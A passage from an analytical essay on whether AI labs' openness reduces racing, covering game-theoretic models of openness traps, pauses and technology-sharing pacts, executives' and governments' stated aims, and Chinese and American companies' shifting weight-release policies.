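| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
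| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 0.26, full openness required | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 7.0 |

The last row shows how a rule requiring full openness can backfire. The rule makes the rival so attractive that the incumbent can't keep the deployer, so the incumbent no longer has a reason to charge a low fee. It raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period use falls by 42 percent while second-period use rises by only 4 percent. The combined benefit to developers, the deployer and users falls by about 3 percent, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

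The trap covers a small range of *k* in this example. The rule has no effect when *k* is below about 0.19, because the incumbent would choose full openness anyway. It is beneficial between about 0.19 and 0.257, and harmful only between about 0.257 and the model's upper limit of 0.267. Other parameter values could enlarge the harmful range or eliminate it.

The result also depends on whether experience carries over to the rival's model. If it does, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the deployer and has less reason to offer a low fee, so the openness trap can disappear. If all the experience carried over, the incumbent would have no advantage left to offset its openness. To measure this, Xu and colleagues propose giving application teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much work they need to complete new tasks with that model and with a rival's.

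The last two columns matter more for racing than total welfare does. With *k* at 0.26 and no openness rule, the incumbent earns 9.5 and the rival earns nothing. Under the rule, the incumbent earns 7.8 and the rival earns 7.0. The rule therefore cuts the reward for arriving first from 9.5 to 0.8, but it also lowers the deployer's profit by about 17 percent. When learning is weak, that reward is only 0.8 even without a rule.

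This comparison is a limited test of method openness. Xu and colleagues leave out the cost of developing a model, and their main analysis assumes that the rival arrives, so it does not show how hard companies would compete to become the incumbent. A published training recipe might also do less than published tools to help a customer switch. The recipe would help rivals build an equally good model, but the customer would still have to learn to use that model.

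Some evidence suggests that developers consider the long term when they choose how open to be. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must have expected later gains. That fits Dominate better than Harvest, in which the incumbent is open to raise revenue now.

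### Being first and being large

An advantage comes from being first if a later company of the same size could not get it. A customer's experience with one model partly meets this test, because it benefits the supplier that reached the customer first and a newcomer can't simply buy it. But a newcomer can cover part of the customer's switching costs through lower prices or technical help. The advantage also applies only to existing customers, so it is worth less while most of the market is still new.

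Default placement depends mainly on a company's size. Google, which was not the first search engine, spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. Meta released Muse Spark years after ChatGPT came out, but could offer it in applications it already owned. With logarithmic returns, an advantage in usage data also goes to the company with the most users, whether or not it was first.

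It is harder to tell whether trust is a first-mover advantage. An early company has more time to build a reputation, but Anthropic built one among software developers after OpenAI had entered the market. The high prices of closed models could be due to that kind of reputation as much as to the habits of early customers.

Owning the application can protect a developer even if it publishes everything. Xu and colleagues also consider a developer and deployer that merge and use only their own model. The merged company chooses full openness because it no longer has an outside customer to lose. A developer with a popular chatbot or coding assistant is in a similar position, although its users can still switch to another product. Open methods would probably reduce its profits less than they would reduce the profits of a company that only sells access to its model.

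An advantage of size can still cause a race. If the largest company gets the best defaults and the most data, each company has a reason to grow before the others, perhaps by selling at a loss. Speed matters less than it would if the first company kept its customers forever, because a wealthy latecomer can still catch up. But a small company with no existing customers may need to move fast to become large.

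Companies may also be competing commercially for a place among the leaders. Interconnects expects the most advanced labs to form an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, like cloud computing today. The first and second companies could earn similar amounts while the sixth earned almost nothing. The leaders would then have little commercial reason to race each other, but companies close to the cutoff could lose a lot by slowing down.

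## What companies and governments expect to win

Companies and governments race for what they expect to win, which may be more or less than the real prize. Statements by executives and officials are imperfect evidence of these expectations, because people who want customers, subsidies or tighter rules for their rivals have reasons to exaggerate. How they use their money and chips is better evidence.

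### What three executives think rivals can copy

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter explaining why the company gave away its Llama models. He expected AI to remain so competitive that releasing any one model would not give away a large advantage over the next best. Meta also didn't make its money by selling access to models. According to Columbia Journalism Review, industry analysts saw a further commercial motive. Meta had no cloud service of its own, and an open model let it work with companies that did, such as Amazon and Google.

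Zuckerberg's reasoning gives the argument for openness only limited support. He thought sharing would cost Meta little because its profits came from elsewhere, which is close to the critics' point about complementary assets. He did not say there was little to win, and by August 2026 he was stressing the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

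In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng called the barriers created by closed models temporary and said that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, because its lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate, and researchers enjoyed seeing others build on their work. He added that copying still takes time and money. Nvidia's chips contain no real secrets, he said, but a rival would need time to build a comparable team and catch up with the next generation.

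Liang said DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, but he also thought Chinese labs were behind in methods. He estimated that they needed twice as much computing power as the world's best labs because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, a fourfold disadvantage puts a lab about six months behind. Publication by the leading American labs could therefore have helped Chinese labs considerably in 2024, though DeepSeek's later progress suggests it has since closed much of the gap.

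DeepSeek had started a price war two months before the interview. It published the design of its V2 model and charged about one-seventieth of OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu AI, a Chinese competitor, cut the price of one of its models five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Five days is too short to redesign a model, and Liang said the large companies' costs were still much higher than his, so the cuts were a response to DeepSeek's prices rather than a result of its published methods. They also show that companies may accept losses to stay in a race. Liang expected only two or three of the other six Chinese model start-ups to survive, which would give each a strong reason to hurry even if the winner earned little.

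In 2026 DeepSeek gave up its policy of not raising outside money. *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) attributes the change to the arrival of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. According to Sinocism (2026), DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang and 1 billion from a national AI investment fund. Believing that secrecy offers little protection did not keep DeepSeek out of an expensive contest. Supporters of openness could reply that Anthropic had kept its methods secret, and that DeepSeek might have felt less pressure if it could have read them. Critics could answer that DeepSeek would still have needed chips, which a published paper could not provide.

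Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason to expect that better methods would not reduce spending at all. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published days after R1 came out, argued that companies use every gain in efficiency to train a more capable model for the same money or more. As an illustration, he imagined that a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. On this scale, a method that doubles efficiency adds about six percentage points at any budget:

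| | $10 million lab | $100 million lab | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Only the larger lab has the method | 40% | 66% | 26 points |
| Both labs have the method | 46% | 66% | 20 points |

Publication removes the advantage of secrecy, but both labs still want to spend as much as they can. Amodei thinks they will, because the most capable systems are so valuable.

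He also predicted that R1's success at matching OpenAI would be hard to repeat. The training method behind reasoning models was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought large gains, so many companies could afford to compete. He expected this to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions. The team behind the WeirdML benchmark found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025. This fits his prediction, although rising costs may not be the only reason the gap has grown since.

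### American policy on models and chips

Amodei thought the largest prize was military. He expected that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that it would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might gain the upper hand by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. Amodei thought this lead might become permanent, because AI can help build better AI.

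Anthropic continued to make this case after DeepSeek published its methods. In May 2026 it called computing power the most important ingredient of the democracies' lead. In a separate statement on open-weight models, it said that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, though distillation could narrow the gap to a few months. Export controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's commercial rivals, so the company has a business interest in making this case.

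American officials have described the prize in similar terms. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. When R1 became famous in January 2025, President Donald Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry and said the industry should be "laser-focused on competing to win". In September 2026 he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes.

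The Trump administration supports open models as a way to win. Its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, encourages American developers to release them, partly because they could become global standards if businesses and researchers around the world adopt them. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls. The administration is therefore willing to let other countries use American models, but it wants to withhold the chips they would need to build better ones.

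This combination makes sense if the critics are right that computing power decides the winner. But officials may also have had little choice of method, because a government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than the spread of an idea that a Chinese company has already published.

### Whether the first state could dominate

The case for a decisive advantage depends on how fast AI could improve itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* opposes racing but takes the possibility of such an advantage seriously. If self-improving AI compressed decades of scientific progress into a few years, a country with a lead of some months might acquire weapons or defenses that its rival could not match in time. Analysts especially worry that it could find and destroy an opponent's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense.

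The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A country that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would need a plan that worked almost perfectly the first time, and it could never test the plan under real conditions. The rival could meanwhile use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has ten submarines at sea and AI gives the attacker a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one submarine survives is

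1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent

Even at 99 percent per submarine, it is almost 10 percent. Few leaders would accept such a risk of nuclear retaliation.

Even if Fearon is right that a country that won the race could not safely invade a nuclear power, it could still gain a huge economic lead and much stronger conventional forces. Fearon's argument is also about what is technically possible, but governments act on what they fear. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a country might attack first because it wrongly believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons.

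Publication would do little to calm that fear unless it covered the newest work. A government that could read every paper from a rival's labs would still wonder what the rival had discovered since, and how its military was using the results. Some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, being first is already worth less than it seems, and publishing would reduce its value less than it would if secrets were safe.

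### Wide adoption as the prize

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a major technology first matters less than using it widely. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve productivity in many industries. In his account, countries gain most when they have enough ordinary engineers and technicians to adapt a technology to thousands of workplaces.

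His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy as its manufacturers in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and in important types of computer chip. Many observers expected it to overtake the United States, but American businesses made wider use of computers and Japan fell behind.

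Ding's three historical cases can't establish a general law, and none of the technologies in them could do research to improve itself. Those technologies also took decades to spread. If an AI lead turned into military dominance within a year or two, the country with better-trained technicians would not have time to benefit from their skills. Ding's argument is stronger if AI-driven discoveries still have to pass through factories, purchasing departments and regulators, as skeptics of very rapid growth expect.

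If Ding is right, governments have less reason to race for the most advanced model, whether or not anyone publishes. But openness might not make countries more equal. Suppose a published method raises the output of every company that adopts it by 10 percent. If the adopters produce 60 percent of one country's output and 30 percent of another's, the first economy grows by 6 percent and the second by 3 percent. Governments might then compete to spread AI faster, which could be wasteful but would put less pressure on the labs that build the most dangerous systems.

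China's stated policy emphasizes adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for more support for open-source communities. China also still aims to lead, and its 2017 strategy set the goal of becoming the world's leading AI power by 2030. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

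Neither China nor the United States is a clear example of a government that relaxed because it could read a rival's research. China may be the best candidate for a government that races less hard than it could, but its shortage of chips gives it good reason to concentrate on using AI, whatever its rivals publish. Its leaders might also doubt that superintelligence is near, or be keeping their most ambitious projects secret. The US government's aims became no more modest after DeepSeek published R1's methods.

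### The winner's advantage and the choice to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much the size of the prize matters when two states decide whether to stop racing. Each state can race toward superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does. *W*, the winner's advantage, is the gap between these two payoffs. It is 0 if the loser does as well as the winner and 1 if the winner takes everything. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which does both states a harm of *C*. A harm of 2 would be twice as bad as a safe win is good.

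Racing also makes a state more likely to win. How much more depends on σ, which the model uses for technological uncertainty. When σ is low, a small gain in speed has a large effect on the outcome. For two evenly matched states and a σ of 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix simplify to two conditions:

- A state will pause if its rival also pauses when C ≥ 2.59W − 1.
- It will pause even if its rival races when C ≥ 9.86W − 1.

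Between these two values, the states either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. The table shows how the values change if the prize gets smaller or speed becomes less decisive.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
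| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller prize makes a joint pause possible at a lower level of danger, as supporters of openness would hope. Making speed less decisive, by raising σ, also helps. Doubling σ does more than halving the prize to make a state willing to pause while its rival races, but less to make it willing to join a joint pause.

In the model, a state that is far behind can have more reason to race than the leader. Suppose the winner takes everything, losing control carries a penalty of 3, and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If it wins by racing, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, so the overall chance is 15 percent of 38 percent,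 or about 6 percent.

If publication erased the lead but left the prize unchanged, the two states could both pause, which would avoid catastrophe, or both race, which would carry a 15 percent chance of it. They would be certain to pause only if the winner's advantage also fell to about 0.4. Openness could therefore replace a fairly small danger with either a much better outcome or a much worse one.

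Roussel and colleagues do not model openness, so the size of openness's effect on *W* is a guess. They also let each state choose only once, and in their equations one state still wins even if both pause. A real moratorium would postpone the prize for both states, which might make the moratorium easier to accept. The paper is a preprint. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

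The paper puts more weight on fear of catastrophe than on what the winner would gain. It cites expert warnings, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes that began to open in November 2023 as signs that this fear is growing. If it is, states could become more willing to pause without any change in what they expect to win. But the leaders who would have to agree to a pause may not share the concern of voters and scientists, and the Trump administration has promised to remove regulations that it thinks stand in the way of winning.

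### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also offer to share its knowledge in return for a rival's cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that make successive discoveries until one reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser is harmed. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

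Under the proposed pact, the laggard does no research on this technology. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both race from then on. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself, so it is certain to win.

Sharing reduces what the leader gains from its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period. The leader gets all of this if it alone has the discovery and half if both states do, so it loses 0.45 in every later period for each older discovery it gives away. In return, it avoids the accidents its rival would have caused and the risk of losing the race. The laggard gets the discoveries without paying for research, which costs 1 per period.

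Whether both accept depends on the gap between them. In the same example, the winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser pays 4:

- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race.
- If it is two behind, both states prefer the pact.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough of winning that it stops sharing.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research without a deal. If the discoveries are worth less, a laggard far enough behind either gives up on its own or accepts a pact, so a large gap prevents the race. If they are worth too much, no pact is possible, however large the gap.

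Shrinking the difference between winning and losing can make a race more likely. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, that difference fell from 5 to 2 per period. The laggard was then willing to accept the pact at any gap between the two states, but the leader no longer feared losing a race enough to offer it, so they raced. This counts against the argument that lower stakes calm competitors, although it applies only where a deal would otherwise have been possible.

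In some cases, the leader can keep the laggard out of the race only by sharing technology. If it pays cash instead, its technological lead keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would resume the race while it still has a chance, so the leader has no reason to start paying. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise. *The IAEA Solution* also reports that such a pact does not always require perfect monitoring, because a laggard may decide that secret research is not worth the expense and the risk of an accident that reveals it.

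The model for the pact is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only restricted the spread of weapons. States without nuclear weapons, several of which were close to being able to build them, demanded something in return, and the final version of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. In some studies, countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of these studies also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons program.

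An AI version of the nuclear bargain would be harder to design. A nuclear power can share reactor technology while withholding the design of a bomb, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Each discovery the leader shared might also help the laggard build the system it had promised not to.

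The pact also differs greatly from free publication, because it works by letting the leader withhold its discoveries from a laggard that breaks the agreement. If the leader publishes everything, its rival gets the discoveries whether or not it stops racing, and the gap may become too small for a deal. The leader would have to offer something else, such as computing power. It couldn't use chips it had already delivered as a threat, because the laggard could keep them and resume the race. Rented computing power would be easier to cut off, but the leader might do that as soon as it was far enough ahead, a problem that can also ruin cash payments.

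## Whether openness can be expected to last

A company that orders chips today is competing for a prize it might win a year or more from now. Its rivals' published papers do little to shrink that prize unless the company also expects those rivals to publish the methods that will decide who wins.

The earlier contest between two developers shows how confident they would have to be. Under secrecy, the laggard's research cost four times as much as the leader's, the prize gap was 90, and the two spent 28.8 in total. Suppose the leader publishes its current methods, which makes their costs equal, and the gap will fall to 40 if the winner later publishes the decisive method too. If both developers give that a probability *q*, they expect a gap of

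40q + 90(1 − q)

When their costs are equal, the competitors spend half the expected gap, which is less than 28.8 only if *q* is above about 65 percent. If *q* is 30 percent, the expected gap is 75 and spending rises to 37.5. Openness that nobody expects to last can therefore intensify a race, because it equalizes the competitors' costs but hardly reduces the prize.

### Openness with a way out

Bostrom describes a policy that many labs might find attractive. A lab would publish freely while advanced AI is far off, then become secretive as the critical stage approaches. Its early findings would probably have become common knowledge by then anyway, so publishing them would not make the final stage of the race closer. But its rivals can't count on a share of the benefits if the lab can stop publishing whenever it likes.

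Bostrom thinks a norm might make openness last, and hiring could help to sustain such a norm. Talented researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a lab that forbids publishing may lose them to one that doesn't. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. A lasting norm would also have the drawback of keeping the race close.

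### Why laggards open and leaders close

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the choice between opening and closing. Each team has a position, which measures its scientific progress, and wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible, or as little behind:

payoff = own position − best rival's position

A team that opens its model gains from outsiders' corrections and improvements, and from a better reputation among potential recruits. Its rivals gain from what it reveals. The team opens its model if it gains more than its strongest rival does.

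In the invented example below, a team that opens its research gains 4 units of progress from outsiders. If the leader opens its research, the second team gains 8 units, because the leader's methods are new to it. If the second team opens its research, the leader gains only 1 unit, because it already knows most of the methods.

| | Leader's position | Second team's position | Laggard's position | Effect on the team that opens |
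|---|---|---|---|---|
| All closed | 100 | 90 | 60 | – |
| Only the leader opens | 104 | 98 | 80 | its lead falls from 10 to 6 |
| Only the laggard opens | 101 | 92 | 64 | its deficit falls from 40 to 37 |

The laggard opens its methods and the leader doesn't, although the leader's methods would add 32 units to the three teams' combined progress and the laggard's would add only 7. A subsidy would have to be worth more than 4 units to persuade the leader to open. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its rules, but Mladenovic and colleagues point out that such exemptions do not necessarily account for a developer's position in the race.

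Teams can also open partially, for instance by releasing weights without the training recipe. Suppose the second team already knows most of what the leader would reveal and gains only 2 from full disclosure, while the laggard gains 42. The leader then maximizes its lead by opening 75 percent of the way, which raises the lead from 10 to 11.5. If it went further, the laggard would overtake the second team and become the leader's closest rival, and full disclosure would cut the lead to 2. A leader can therefore release some things that help distant competitors without shrinking its lead, such as a smaller model that its closest rival can already match.

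If teams behave this way, those that share their research openly because they are behind will tend to stop as they catch up. Competitors who understand this will not expect the decisive method to be public.

The model cannot show whether openness lowers the stakes, because it assumes a winner-take-all race in which a unit of lead is worth the same however much anyone publishes. The payoff also only loosely matches winner-take-all, since a laggard gains by moving from 40 behind to 37 behind even though it would still lose. Each team chooses only once, and Mladenovic and colleagues leave the effect of public commitments to later work.

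### What American companies have done

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method.

Google, which published the transformer in 2017, has also become less open. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish and was holding back some strategic papers on generative AI for six months. Rivals have often passed OpenAI's best model in three or four months, so a six-month embargo could last longer than the advantage it protects. Such a delay is far from the instant publication in Gan's model.

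OpenAI moved partly in the other direction in August 2025, when it released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first language models with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019, but OpenAI did not release their training data. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept the weights closed. The gpt-oss models probably gave Google and Anthropic little they didn't already have, so releasing them fits the prediction that a leader will open what does not help its closest rivals.

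Meta fits this pattern less well. After years of releasing the weights of its Llama models, it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, when OpenAI was ahead. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights. After two changes of policy in four months, rivals would have little basis for predicting whether Meta will release the weights of its most important future model.

### What Chinese developers have done

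Alibaba has changed course even more often:

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | closed |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni | closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | open |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | closed |

*The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes Qwen3-Max as Alibaba's first major model without open weights. The company said it would continue to release models in "developer-friendly sizes" and charge for access to the most capable ones. It then released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that matched the best Western models on Alibaba's own tests (The Decoder, *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*, 2026). Three months later it released the successor, Qwen4-Max, without open weights. *Qwen4-Max Released* (TecAdmin, 2026) quotes a promise of smaller open-weight models from the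 same series, with no release date.

Alibaba's position in the race doesn't explain this sequence. It withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max when it was well behind, then released those of Qwen3.8-Max when it claimed to have nearly caught up. It withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max even though that model was not clearly ahead. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that it narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, 75.7 to 74.2, but lost on another, 48.5 to 59.6. Moonshot kept releasing weights as it came closer to the American leaders.

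The Chinese government could make these decisions for the companies. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI but also for "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. On October 16 it proposed export controls that would cover methods as well as weights. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, companies would need a license to export the source code, architecture or training techniques of a model that met any of three conditions:

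- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached
- it had at least two trillion parameters, as four Chinese models did
- it ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to release models before the rules take effect. It also exempts paid online access, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), so the final rules could favor closed models over open ones. But the same article reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the procedures for releasing their models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing it can stop the release of open models but has not yet done so. That power matters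 to rivals trying to predict whether models will stay open, even if officials never use it.

Qwen4-Max exceeds the parameter threshold, and Alibaba launched it the day after the consultation on the draft was due to end. The timing is weak evidence that the draft caused Alibaba to keep the model closed, because Alibaba had already withheld weights a year earlier.

### Commercial and safety motives

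The need for revenue explains much of the Chinese companies' retreat from openness in early 2026. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the closed models from Alibaba and Z.ai to this need, because Chinese labs have far less outside funding than American ones and the state had not paid for open development. Alibaba also wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years.

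Commercial motives can favor openness too. Thorbecke notes in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* that free models bring attention to smaller labs and weaken the advantage American companies hope to gain from their spending. A developer can also earn money from a model it gives away. For example, Alibaba added business features to its hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max, as 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reports. All these reasons depend on market conditions, so they don't guarantee that developers will keep releasing models openly.

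Developers also withhold technology because they fear misuse. This reason is strongest for weights, because nobody can recall them once they are downloaded, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. It is weaker for expensive training recipes, which few criminals could afford to use, although a hostile government could. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for the omissions in its GPT-4 report. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time but safety would become more important later.

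Some developers have tried to reduce the danger without closing their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to assist cyberattacks, and that Z.ai warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3. Alibaba removed training data that would have improved Qwen4-Max's attack skills but still kept the weights closed. If the filtering worked, Alibaba had less reason to keep them closed for safety, though it may have doubted that filtering was enough.

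Developers' commercial and safety reasons for secrecy are likely to grow as AI improves, because a more capable model is worth more to its owner and can do more harm if misused. A developer's openness about today's models is therefore weak evidence that it will be open about a system that could win the race.

Some openness could last without any promise from the leaders, because there will usually be a developer that is behind and has a reason to publish. If followers keep publishing as quickly as DeepSeek did with R1, a leader can expect to have a new method to itself for only a few months. But that will not reduce the pressure to be first if a few months' lead is enough to decide the race. Followers may also lack the chips to rediscover methods that need very large experiments. Many of the most active open developers are Chinese, so a single change in Beijing's licensing policy could make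 several of them stop publishing at once.

### What could make sharing binding

A public pledge is the easiest commitment to make. OpenAI's charter also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified, which limits how much rivals can rely on the promise. Bostrom suggests that a neutral third party could monitor labs and help settle disagreements, but it would need some power over the labs to enforce a pledge.

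Licenses are more binding, but they cover only what a developer has already released. Alibaba published versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its WAN video model under Apache 2.0, which gives users permanent rights if they follow its terms. Version 2.5 was available only through Alibaba's paid service. According to Jordamøn, more than 100 developers supported an unsuccessful request for its weights. A stricter "copyleft" license can require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. A rival could avoid that requirement by reading the paper and writing its own code, because copyright does not protect ideas.

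A law could require labs to publish future methods. Regulators would struggle to enforce it, since a lab could leave out an important detail that outsiders might not know existed. Companies might also change their prices in ways that undo some of the benefit, as in Xu and colleagues' openness trap. A national law would not bind foreign labs. A later government could also repeal it or, as China's draft shows, restrict the export of the same methods.

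A treaty could commit several countries to sharing their research, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than find a secret algorithm. Countries can also leave treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If a lead of a few months could decide an AI race, a similar clause would let a country stop sharing just when its discoveries mattered most. Stafford and Trager's technology-for-restraint pact gives both sides a stronger reason to comply, but it does not cover the final discovery.

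Joint ownership shares the prize directly, so it can work even if methods stay secret. Bostrom mentions joint research ventures and cross-holdings, in which companies own stock in one another. Suppose the winner of a market is worth 100 and the loser 20, and each company's original shareholders own 75 percent of it and 25 percent of its rival. They get 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 if their company wins and 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 40 if it loses, so the gap between winning and losing falls from 80 to 40. If they owned half of each company, the gap would disappear.

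Competition authorities might block such an arrangement, because companies that own much of each other have less reason to compete on price. Shareholders could also sell their stakes, and executives who want to run the winning company might race anyway. Existing stakes are often one-sided. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would recover some of its losses if Anthropic won, but Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google. Stock would also do little to reassure governments. If Chinese officials feared the military use of an American lab's AI, owning shares in the lab would not make them feel safer, and the American government could freeze those shares in a crisis.
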